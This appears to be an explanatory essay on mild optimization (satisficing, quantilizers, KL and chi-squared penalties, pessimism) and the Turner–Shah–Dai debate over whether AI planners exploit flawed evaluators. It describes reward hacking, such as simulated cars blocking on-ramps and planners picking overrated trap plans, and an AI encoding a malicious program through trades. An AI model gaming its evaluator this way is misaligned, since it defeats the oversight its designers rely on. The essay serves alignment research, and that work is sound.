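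Restricting what a plan can contain also helps. An evaluator that compares numerical settings for a diamond press is harder to manipulate than one that reads pages of persuasive English. When a program can verify the result, as with a formal proof, the designer should use it and reserve the learned judge for what the program can't check.

Before relying on the evaluator, a designer should have someone train a new attacker against its latest version, with at least as much computing power and access as the planner will have. Old attacks are a poor test. KataGo repeatedly withstood them and then lost to new ones. A failed attack is some evidence that the evaluator is safe against planners of similar ability, but little evidence that it is safe against a much more capable one, so the designer has to repeat the test whenever the planner improves.

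How much harm a mistake does matters as much as how likely it is. If a bad plan wastes a batch of graphite and the operators can see the waste, an evaluator that is fooled once a month may be acceptable. Shah's standard is achievable in that case, and Turner's estimate of 95% is no reason to abandon the design. But if the planner is as capable as its evaluator, can query it freely and may propose plans that nobody can reverse, a single successful attack could do permanent harm, and the designer has little reason, given the record in Go, to expect every attack to fail.

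## Limiting how strongly the planner selects

A designer who expects the evaluator to overrate some plan can still use it if the planner doesn't search too hard for a high score. Yudkowsky calls this mild optimization. His example in Arbital's *Mild optimization* is an AI told to paint one car pink, which should paint the car and stop rather than keep working for tiny increases in its score. He thinks mild optimization could reduce the demands on the other parts of a design, but warns designers not to use it as a reason to leave known flaws in those parts.

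A mild planner still favours plans that the evaluator overrates, though less strongly. A designer therefore needs to know how much protection each method gives and how much it reduces the quality of the plans.

### Accepting any plan above a threshold

*Satisficing* means accepting any plan that scores at or above some threshold. Capping the AI's utility doesn't have the same effect. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes expected utility, it will prefer a 99.99% chance of a pink car to a 99.9% chance, and it can always use more energy to make success slightly more likely.

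A threshold on expected utility, say 0.95, allows the AI to stop. But as Arbital points out, it doesn't rule out extreme plans, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes. A plan to build a second AI that maximizes, or to rewrite the first one as a maximizer, might pass too.

The outcome therefore depends on how the planner picks among the plans that pass. One simple rule is to draw plans from the base distribution until one passes. In the earlier example, errors are normal with σ = 1, and one plan in 100,000 is a trap that scores 50 but is worth −5.

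| Threshold | Plans that pass | Share of these that are traps | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 59 | 0.06% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 4,700 | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1 in 96,000 | 96% | −4.7 |

Raising the threshold removes honest plans but leaves the traps. A million plans include about ten traps, and at a threshold of 7, fewer than one honest plan remains on average. Turner made this objection without the numbers, arguing that a random plan that passes a high diamond threshold may still involve building a malign superintelligence.

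High thresholds can fail even without traps. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors also applies to a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans, so raising the threshold can lower the average value of those plans back to that of the base distribution.

Designers can also limit the evaluator's output, for example to between 0 and 1, which stops rare errors from producing enormous scores. Turner accepted that some good plans would then get the top score, but he expected many bad ones to get it too. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded scores in some cases, but point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses, which matter a great deal in finance.

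### Quantilizing

A designer who sets a threshold on the score may not know how selective it makes the planner. The designer who chose 7 in the example may not have realised that only one plan in 96,000 would pass. In a paper she presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed setting that fraction directly. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each plan's chance proportional to how often the base distribution proposes it. With q = 1/100, it picks from the top 1%.

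Let P(p) be the probability that the base distribution proposes plan p, and let c(p) be a hidden cost, zero or more, that the score leaves out. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q. No plan's probability can therefore exceed P(p)/q. Multiply by the cost of each plan and add up:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

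The designer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful. Suppose one plan in a million is catastrophic and q = 1/100. The chance of a catastrophe is then at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000, even if the catastrophic plan has the highest score, in which case argmax would choose it every time.

A quantilizer is easy to approximate when q isn't too small. The planner can draw 10,000 plans, score them and pick one of the top 100 at random. On average, the 10,000 plans include 0.01 catastrophic ones, and each has at most a 1% chance of being picked, so the bound of one in 10,000 still holds. *Explained simply*, an online discussion of quantilizers, mentions best-of-n selection as a simpler method that is almost as good. Picking the best of 100 plans has the same bound, because the planner draws only 100 plans. In the example with σ = 1 and no traps, the chosen plan's average value is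 1.8, compared with 1.9 when picking at random from the top 1%.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same guarantee, and *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a method makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, that plan could carry all of the hidden cost, and the guarantee would fail. Within that limit, the planner gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring plans 1/q times as likely and never choosing the rest.

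Lowering q raises the average score slowly, but it weakens the guarantee because the possible hidden harm grows in proportion to 1/q. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, each plan's worth is its score minus its hidden harm, and the hidden harm averages 0.01 over the base distribution. The worst-case average worth is then the mean score of the top fraction q minus 0.01/q. It is 1.7 for the top 10% of plans, peaks at about 1.9 for the top 3%, and falls to 1.7 for the top 1% and −6.6 for the top 0.1%.

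Quantilizing also handles the maximizer problem better than satisficing does. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. For example, if people would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, the bound implies that a quantilizer with q = 1/100 that starts from human behaviour will do so at most once in 10,000.

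### Conditions on the quantilizer's bound

The bound accounts for hidden losses but not hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have an unforeseen benefit of 1,000 and half an unforeseen loss of 1,000, so the base distribution breaks even. If the plans with losses score higher, the quantilizer keeps them and discards the plans whose benefits would have offset them. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. If hidden losses can't exceed some small amount, the planner may do better by choosing the highest-scoring plan. Quantilization is most suitable when a plan can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better.

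Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. A quantilizer with a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per decision may have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1% for the base distribution.

That calculation assumes that each decision is dangerous or safe regardless of the others. If the harm comes from a combination of decisions, the factors multiply. With q = 1/100, a harmful pair of decisions can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a harmful triple a million times as likely. A triple that the base distribution would produce once in a million attempts could then become certain.

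Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely, so neither choice can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program, the AI could write a malicious program one trade at a time.

Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole policies, meaning complete rules for every decision, instead of over each decision. The cap then applies to entire sequences of decisions, but the improvement is much smaller. If the scores of T decisions are independent, normal and add up, the top 1% of policies beat the average by 2.67/√T standard deviations per decision. For 100 decisions that is 0.27, compared with 2.67 when the planner quantilizes each decision separately.

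*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes an intermediate approach to problems with finitely many states and actions. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty that adds up over time, which excludes cases like the share trades. Under that assumption, it gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

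### Where the base distribution comes from

Turner asked what the base distribution would be and how a designer would choose the fraction q so that most of the plans in it made real diamonds. He doubted that any suitable fraction exists if every sequence of actions is equally likely. Nearly all sequences accomplish nothing, so the top 1% accomplish very little. The designer would need a tiny q to reach the plans that make diamonds, and the bound would then permit almost anything.

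MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. A quantilizer that used these weights would be a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and it would inherit the human's habits. Today a designer might use a language model trained on human writing as a rough substitute for these weights. The quantilizer's guarantee would then depend on how often the model proposes catastrophic plans, which is very hard to measure if the rate is one in a billion.

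The method is also poorly suited to goals that the base distribution almost never achieves. If only one human plan in a trillion would cure a disease, the planner needs a q of about one in a trillion to find it. Catastrophic plans would then have to be rarer than one in 10¹⁶ to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000. Arbital raises the related worry that a quantilizer may not achieve good long-run outcomes because they are very improbable to begin with.

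One critic described a quantilizer as roughly a perfect optimizer that can use only log₂(1/q) bits of information to specify its choice, and called the idea a failure for that reason. For q = 1/100, the limit is about 6.6 bits. This is a serious limit for a designer who wants a new cure, but it matters little when engineers already propose decent diamond presses and the designer only wants a somewhat better one.

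### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Developers who train language models against a reward model commonly use a penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. The original model serves as the *reference policy*, and training aims for

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Without other limits, the optimal policy under this formula multiplies each plan's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), which grows exponentially with the plan's score.

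The chi-squared divergence measures distance as the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, where w is the factor by which the new policy multiplies a plan's probability. With this penalty, the best policy gives plans below some cut-off score a factor of zero, and above the cut-off the factor rises linearly with the score. A quantilizer's factor, by contrast, never exceeds 1/q.

In the trap example, suppose the designer tunes each method so that it chooses a trap once in 1,000 decisions. The table gives the average value of the chosen plan when traps score 50 and when they score 6.

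| Method | Traps score 50 | Traps score 6 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Best of 100 plans | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A KL penalty strong enough to stop the policy from choosing a trap that scores 50 leaves it almost no room to improve. The designer would also need to know the trap's score in advance to set the penalty. If the designer tunes the KL and chi-squared penalties for traps that score 6, but the traps score 50, the policy with the KL penalty chooses a trap almost every time, and the policy with the chi-squared penalty chooses one about 1.2% of the time. The quantilizer's risk of choosing a trap stays at one in 1,000.

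### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence by making extremely overrated plans slightly more likely. In the earlier example with Student's t errors, about one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises this chance to one in 1,000 increases its average score by about 1.5, all of it error, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, the same increase would require about 0.38 nats, nearly thirty times as much.

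Kwa and colleagues prove a much better result when value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of value and light-tailed (their tails thin out at least exponentially). The average value then grows without bound as the designer relaxes the penalty.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one test of the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous.

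They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger reward model overrated. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was astronomically unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and would raise the average score by about 0.02. This is encouraging evidence about those two reward models, although a stronger search might find worse sequences.

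Light-tailed errors alone don't make the KL penalty safe. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so answers with large errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on flawed reward models has worked as well as it has.

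Kwa and colleagues' theorem also shows only that harmful policies with low divergence exist, not that training will find them. They think score and divergence are more likely to rise together, and they worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed level. When the score is already high and errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

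### Guarantees from a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. It requires the score and the true reward to have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. The new policy must also avoid anything the reference policy never does. Measure the rise in average score and the rise in average true reward in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

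rise in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [rise in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

When the score and the true reward are both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the score equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with the same mean and standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so the remainder can add at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the average score. Subtracting this from the rise in score and dividing by r gives the bound.

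Suppose r = 0.9 and the score rises by 1.5 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 4. The true reward must then rise by at least (1.5 − 0.87)/0.9, or 0.7 standard deviations. If the score rises by 2 but the divergence is 25, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer with a good estimate of r can use the formula to decide when to stop training. A few hundred test cases may not be enough to estimate r well, because they probably won't include a very rare plan with an enormous error.

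Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to penalize differences in how often the two policies reach each situation, called the *occupancy measure*, instead of the usual differences in the actions they take there. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

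They tested the penalties in simulators where optimizing the score alone leads to reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, for instance, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
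|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (a toy grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse in the "no penalty" column. Comparing situations as well as actions mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. For blood glucose, a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on situations alone gave the best result, −10.24.

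Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model, using a large reward model's score as the true reward. For a model that writes a single reply, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. The average true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalized scores is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

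These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because each method used the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength. Chi-squared and situation-based penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would do less harm with them. The pandemic result also shows that caution limits performance, since a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65 there.

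### Lowering scores where the evaluator is uncertain

A pessimistic planner reduces each score by an allowance for error and picks the plan with the highest reduced score. In the earlier comparison, a familiar diamond press scored 3 with an error standard deviation of σ = 1, and an exotic process scored 6 with σ = 3. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2 for the press and 3 for the exotic process, so the planner picks the exotic process. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 1 for the press and 0 for the exotic process, so it picks the press.

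If the reduced score never exceeds a plan's true worth, the chosen plan is worth at least as much as the highest reduced score, and therefore at least as much as the reduced score of a plan the designers already trust. However, a pessimistic planner rejects good plans merely because they are unfamiliar.

Ordinary best-of-n selection makes no such allowance. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in an unfavourable case, best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √(n·ε²), where ε² is the evaluator's average squared error over the base distribution.

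A simple case gives a shortfall of that size. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and one answer in n is bad but overrated by the evaluator by √n·ε. This adds ε² to the average squared error. For large n, a list of n answers contains a bad answer about 63% of the time. If the planner picks a bad answer whenever one appears, the average loss is about 0.63·√n·ε. With ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.06 for a list of 100 and 0.63 for a list of 10,000, although the evaluator is almost perfect on ordinary answers.

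The experiments on school mathematics in *From Curiosity to Caution* give pessimism some support. Another cautious approach is to stop adding candidates before the search reaches its hacking threshold.

Pessimism fails when the evaluator is confidently wrong. An evaluator trained without examples of the clear crystal may still classify it as diamond with full confidence, and then it subtracts nothing from the score for uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble doesn't help if the other members make the same mistake. A grader-optimizer that aims at the reduced score will also search for plans whose uncertainty the evaluator underestimates, so it can exploit errors in the reduced score as it could in the original.

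Quantilizing needs no uncertainty estimate because it assumes the worst case. Arbital describes it as the best response to an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the average outcome of actions drawn from the base distribution stays within limits. A designer who chooses it relies on the base distribution being safe instead of on the evaluator correctly estimating where its evaluations may be wrong.

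### Whether a mild planner can compete

Wei Dai objects that an AI that searches less thoroughly will lose to one that searches harder, and this objection applies to all these methods. He would therefore like a solution to alignment that doesn't require giving up argmax.

Turner answered that an agent that ignores large parts of the plan space can use the effort for useful planning that an argmax agent wastes on guarding against its own search. Dai asked whether such an agent wasn't still using argmax over the remaining plans. Turner thought that description was misleading because he usually considers at most three plans himself, and most of the work goes into coming up with them.

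Turner's reply is convincing about exhaustive search, but no rival will search exhaustively, and Dai's rival only has to search more than the mild planner. In the example with normal errors and no traps, the best of a million plans is worth 3.4 on average and a plan from the top 1% is worth 1.9, so the rival wins. If one plan in 100,000 is a trap, the rival's plan is worth −5. Who is right depends on the evaluator's errors, which neither Turner nor Dai measured.

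Where a program can check the results, as with formal proofs, the stronger search wins and the designer has little reason to limit it. The choice is harder when an evaluator judges competitive success well but side effects badly. MIRI gives the example of an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Such an AI could beat a rival that searches less strongly and do serious damage in the process. Turner's point about wasted effort doesn't help here, because the score accurately measures what lets the AI win.

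Another participant in the discussion said that refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans might be acceptable if planning turned out to be ineffective, or if developers could persuade everyone else to refuse too. Otherwise, someone has to find a way to get the benefits of planning safely. A designer who chooses a mild planner for a competitive setting therefore relies partly on regulation or agreement among developers, unless the stronger planners' mistakes harm the people who run them.

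| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The score reaches the threshold | Plans that score higher | A high threshold may admit mostly traps |
| Quantilizing | Expected hidden cost at most 1/q times the base distribution's | Plans that the base distribution rarely proposes | Unsafe base distribution; harm from combined decisions |
| KL penalty | Rising value if errors are light-tailed and independent | Some improvement in score | Heavy-tailed errors; rare plans with extreme scores |
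| Chi-squared penalty | A minimum rise in true reward, given r and χ² | Behaviour far from the reference policy | r is wrong, or the bound is negative |
| Pessimism | Worth at least the reduced score, if the allowance is large enough | Good but unfamiliar plans | The evaluator is confidently wrong |

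## Letting the agent's goal direct what it considers

A mild planner limits how strongly it favours high-scoring plans, but it may still consider any plan. Turner's own remedy applies earlier, when the agent decides what to think about. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid thoughts that would fool it, since a fooled agent makes fewer diamonds. Turner concludes that designers don't need an evaluator that is right about every possible plan.

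He claims that an agent's values can be imperfect, and that they direct its search rather than being the thing it searches to maximize. He also claims that a *reflective* agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will avoid adversarial inputs to its own values.

### Why values can be imperfect

Turner relies on *shard theory*, an account of motivation that he developed with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. It treats a value as a shard, a collection of small influences on decisions, each active only in certain situations. In Turner's example, a person who values candy has separate influences that make them grab candy when they see it, plan to get some when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. A real person would have thousands of these influences, built up by a lifetime of rewards.

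Values can survive many small changes, but not every change. The person would still value candy if they stopped salivating, or if they had to be slightly hungrier before they went looking for some. But if the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy throughout, they would eat flowers when they were hungry.

A value can also go badly wrong in one situation without ruining everything else. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this and starts out somewhere else, he can stay away from the house and try to change. By contrast, if an agent takes the argmax over all plans, its evaluator can cause a disaster by overrating a single plan.

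Byrnes points out that evaluators can be tolerant too. An evaluator that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and averages the results would work about as well if a few of the patterns were missing. So this tolerance comes partly from having many components, and a designer can get it without adopting shard theory.

A more serious objection from Shah is that the dangerous errors are not missing pieces. Suppose the trainers mistake a photograph of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the AI for producing it. The AI may come to value photographs of diamonds, and it will pursue them with all its intelligence. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

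Two examples about school show where Turner and Shah differ. Turner compares a student who cares slightly more about grades with one who cares slightly more about learning, and expects both to do well. Shah imagines a student who values challenging work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Turner's claim holds for agents like his two students, whose values differ in emphasis, but it doesn't help with Shah's student, who values the wrong thing.

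### How values direct thinking

Turner tells a story about value-child, the boy who cares about working hard. The boy arrives at school and his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during math and learn less. He traces the problem to the conversation and looks for a way out. He asks a friend about problem 3 of the homework and starts walking away.

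The boy's values lead him to ask how to get away from the conversation, and he stops planning when he has an answer. He never looks for the plan he would rate most highly. Turner says it isn't meaningful to maximize a value of this kind, because a value is an influence on decisions and needn't produce a number. One could search for the plan that activates a person's values most strongly, but he expects the result to be useless, such as lying on the floor and twitching.

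An agent can decide what to think about in the same way. Suppose the diamond AI has a free hour. It could improve its diamond press, or it could imagine in detail a superintelligence that argues for some other plan. The AI predicts that imagining the superintelligence would probably convince it of something false, and that it would end up with fewer diamonds, so it works on the press.

The AI made this choice without knowing what the superintelligence would have argued. That is the main advantage of Turner's approach, because recognising a dangerous line of thought in advance is often easier than finding the flaw in each plan it produces. A person can refuse to meet a skilled swindler without being able to refute the sales pitch. But the method works only when the danger is recognisable in advance, and an hour of ordinary engineering that will end in a badly overrated design looks much the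 same beforehand as one that will end in a good design.

Turner accepts that no agent can escape the optimizer's curse completely. For example, if he is choosing among three research projects and considers the best one while in a bad mood, he may reject it. He expects such mistakes to be fairly small, because he isn't looking for plans that would cause large ones.

### Turner's pseudocode

Turner's sketch of a values-executor is a short piece of pseudocode, an informal program. He says that it leaves a lot out. It uses a *world model*, which predicts what a plan will lead to, and a diamond shard, which scores the prediction. The program works as follows:

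1. Start with an empty plan, which means doing nothing.
2. Predict the consequences of the plan and score them by the number of diamonds.
3. Ask the world model for five possible modifications to the current plan.
4. Apply the first modification to get a new plan, and predict the new plan's consequences.
5. If the new plan scores higher than the current one, keep it and go back to step 3. Otherwise, try the next modification.
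6. If none of the five is an improvement, carry out the current plan. This may involve a different kind of search, after which the agent can plan again.

The published version has a mistake in step 4. After creating the new plan, it predicts the consequences of the old one by calling `getConseq(plan)` instead of `getConseq(newPlan)`. If the predictions are consistent, the program compares the old plan's score with itself, never finds an improvement, and does nothing forever. The published code also carries out its plan after each group of five modifications, even if it has just found an improvement. According to its comments, the program should keep searching until it can't find an improvement, and the steps above follow the comments.

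Here is a run of the corrected program with invented numbers. Doing nothing yields no diamonds, so the first plan scores 0.

| Round | Modification | Predicted diamonds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the workshop for loose diamonds | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | Search the workshop twice | 2 | Reject |
| 2 | Press graphite into diamond instead | 1,000 | Keep |
| 3 | Compare a million designs and build the one that scores highest | 300 | Reject |
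| 3 | Run the press at night as well | 1,900 | Keep |
| 4 | Five other changes | At most 1,900 | Reject all, then run the press day and night |

The program examined ten modifications. The most important was the round 3 plan to search a million designs, because it involved searching widely. The world model predicted that the winning design would probably be a fake, so the plan scored only 300. A world model that ignored the agent's own errors might have predicted 50,000 diamonds, and the program would have kept the plan.

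Turner's third claim depends on this prediction, but the pseudocode doesn't show how the world model makes it. According to a comment, the agent predicts consequences "reflectively", but the line below it is an ordinary call to the world model. The pseudocode also doesn't show how the world model generates the five modifications. If one of them involved growing the clear crystal that the shard miscounts as 40,000 diamonds, the program would keep that modification.

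### How much error a run selects

The program looks at only five modifications at a time, but the total depends on how often it finds an improvement. Suppose first that each modification replaces the whole plan with an independent draw from the base distribution, and that every draw scores higher than doing nothing. Keeping each improvement is then the same as keeping the best plan so far. The program stops when five draws in a row fail to improve on it, which takes

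exp(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 9.8

draws on average. The selected error is therefore close to that of a best-of-10 search, or about one standard deviation of true value when the evaluator's errors are as large as the spread of value (σ = 1). This supports Turner's view that an agent can plan without selecting much error.

However, his program modifies plans instead of replacing them, so errors can build up. Suppose each modification changes the plan's true value by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changes the evaluator's error by an independent amount with the same distribution. Half of all modifications then look like improvements. All five modifications in a group fail to look like improvements only once in 32 groups, so a run keeps 31 modifications and examines 62 on average.

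Each modification that the program keeps raises the score by 1.13 on average. After 31 of them, the score has risen by about 35, of which 17.5 is value and 17.5 is error. A planner that instead picked the highest-scoring plan from a list of finished plans, each with 31 random modifications, would need about 125,000 plans to reach the same score. Trying 62 small modifications and keeping about half of them can therefore select as strongly as picking from that whole list.

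The number of modifications per group also has a large effect. With ten at a time, all ten fail in only one of every 1,024 groups, so the average run keeps 1,023 modifications. Real runs would usually end sooner, because improvements become harder to find as a plan gets better.

With independent normal errors, this strong selection is still worthwhile because half the gain is real. Plans like the crystal are the problem. If one modification in 10,000 leads to it, a run that examines 62 modifications finds it about 0.6% of the time, and an agent that makes a thousand such runs will almost certainly find it at least once. Reflection has to make these proposals rarer, and how much rarer matters more than how many plans the agent considers at once.

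### An agent that distrusts its own top score

Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the debate, proposed a different explanation of why an agent would avoid a wide search. In his framework, the agent tries to meet an ideal standard, which its evaluator only approximates. The agent uses the evaluator to judge the plan of searching widely and choosing whatever scores highest. The evaluator takes into account that some plans must score very highly by its own methods and badly by the ideal standard. It therefore rates the wide search as a bad plan, and the agent doesn't carry it out.

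Under this framework, an agent would also have a reason to improve its evaluator, because the present evaluator will approve a replacement that it rates as closer to the ideal.

Such an agent would have to calculate how many plans to search. In the earlier example with σ = 1, where one plan in 100,000 is a trap worth −5, an agent that knew these figures would search between 2,000 and 3,000 plans and get an average value of 2.3.

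But if the agent believed traps were a hundred times rarer than they are, it would search about 180,000 plans and choose a trap more than 80% of the time. The agent's judgement about its own search can therefore be wrong in the same way as its judgement about plans. Yudkowsky's objection to the Bayesian correction applies here too, because the method is only as good as the agent's estimate of its own errors.

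Turner liked the idea of an agent that knows its evaluations are unreliable, but he disagreed with the ideal standard, at least as a description of people. In his view, people have only crude impulses, some of which influence how they think, and no separate, sophisticated utility function that the impulses approximate. He believes these impulses are enough to explain why someone would want to judge plans better.

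Dai's difficulty was that he couldn't say what his own ideal was. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Dai doesn't have a version he would consider safe to optimize. He also first read about it on a blog, and he asked what ideal he could have been approximating before that day. If he later decided it was a bad idea, he would need some other standard for rejecting it.

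This matters less for a diamond maker than for an AI that is supposed to promote human values. Laboratories can test diamonds, so the agent can learn how often the plans it rates highest have produced fakes, and use that record to limit its search without a complete account of the ideal. Human values have no comparable test, and an agent that follows Hebbar's framework would have to estimate its distance from a standard that nobody has written down.

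### Where the plans come from

Shah replies that a list of plans isn't safe just because it is as short as Turner's usual three. The plans aren't random, he argues, so their safety depends on how the agent came up with them. He considers several reasons they might be safe.

The plans an agent considers might resemble plans that people or AIs have tried before. Shah thinks this would help for a while, but people will eventually want an AI to produce new plans. The plans might come from a safe subset of all plans, but then someone has to specify the subset and explain why the agent stays inside it. Good values might produce the plans, but then someone has to explain how the agent got those values. Or the agent might not have selected the plans strongly for anything, in which case Shah suspects it isn't very capable.

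Turner objected that Shah's argument was too abstract, and that the details of how an agent thinks change the conclusion. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman grade plans differently, and they also come up with different plans, because each has spent years learning about what they care about. Similarly, an agent that has learned to make diamonds won't have practised fooling its own evaluator.

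Shah accepted most of these details but didn't see how they helped. Turner had compared finished agents, but if an agent's habits of thought come from its training, the argument for its safety has to be about the training. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, although Turner has also written about how training might produce such an agent.

Another discussion of Turner's argument concerned the "liemond", a fake diamond that is much easier to make than a real one but that the agent's values count as a diamond. A critic imagined an AI that could simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds, or research liemonds. A reflective AI rejects simulating other superintelligences because they might manipulate it. It then chooses liemonds because it can make far more of them, and by its own values this is not an error.

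A defender of Turner's position answered that the agent would have no reason to think of liemonds. It wants diamonds, so it reads about how diamonds form or asks a jeweller, and what it learns will help it make real ones. Making liemonds requires a different process, which it wouldn't discover by accident. Its idea of a diamond should also become more accurate as it finds more real ones.

The critic thought this underestimated an intelligent agent, and compared it to a person who values saving lives. Such a person might decide that copying people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation would save many lives. Human evolution never rewarded that idea, and the copies wouldn't have genes, yet people think of it. The critic also doubted that habits of avoiding bad plans would carry over to new situations any better than the values themselves. If the habits ruled out 995 of a thousand ways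 to make liemonds, a good planner would still look for the other five.

The critic and the defender disagreed partly about what the agent is trying to do, since the critic pictured a grader-optimizer and the defender pictured a values-executor. Turner's remedy is meant for values-executors, and the defender is right that such an agent won't set out to find liemonds. But the agent may still come across one while trying to make diamonds more cheaply, and it will see no reason to reject it. Reflection protects the agent from what it would itself consider mistakes, so a designer has to make sure that the agent's own standard excludes fake diamonds.

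How the part that proposes plans is trained also matters. One participant expects a generator of possible futures to learn to produce adversarial inputs if it is rewarded for futures that the evaluator scores highly. He contrasts this with a generator rewarded only for realistic futures, which would let the agent generate 10,000 and choose the best, a much weaker form of selection. Turner's pseudocode is compatible with either generator, so anyone who builds the planner should check which signals train the part that suggests modifications.

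### Dangerous ideas after a short search

Dai also objects that people already plan in roughly the way Turner recommends. They consider few plans and can reflect on their own thinking, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. Dai infers that dangerous thoughts are common enough for a limited search to find them.

Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else is doing the optimizing, such as a swindler or cult leader who adjusts an idea until people accept it. Dai agreed that this happens, but said that many strange religions and philosophies come from people who sincerely try to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner then raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, and added that major religions have presumably changed over time in ways that help them spread, even if nobody intended it. He still held that a reflective agent tries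 to avoid dangerous thoughts.

Dai then argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search about as much as the society does. A higher proportion of its thoughts might also be dangerous, since it would be thinking about unfamiliar things. Turner had asked for the risk in numbers, but neither of them gave any. Suppose a person considers three plans a day for 50 years, or about 55,000 plans, and that one plan in ten billion is a catastrophic idea that seems good. One person would then have about a one in 180,000 chance of ever considering such an idea, but a group of a million people would consider five or six on average.

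An AI that did the planning of those million people would also encounter five or six such ideas. For it to have only a 1% chance of encountering any, reflection would have to make them more than 500 times rarer. The AI may also be in a worse position than the society. When one person has a terrible idea, others can often recognize this and refuse to help. If the AI's copies share values and a world model, they are likely to make the same mistake.

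Dai would prefer to understand what correct reasoning is, so that an AI could safely consider any thought, or at least know which thoughts are dangerous. He calls this solving metaphilosophy. It would be a more complete solution than Turner's, but it is a research goal that designers cannot use yet.

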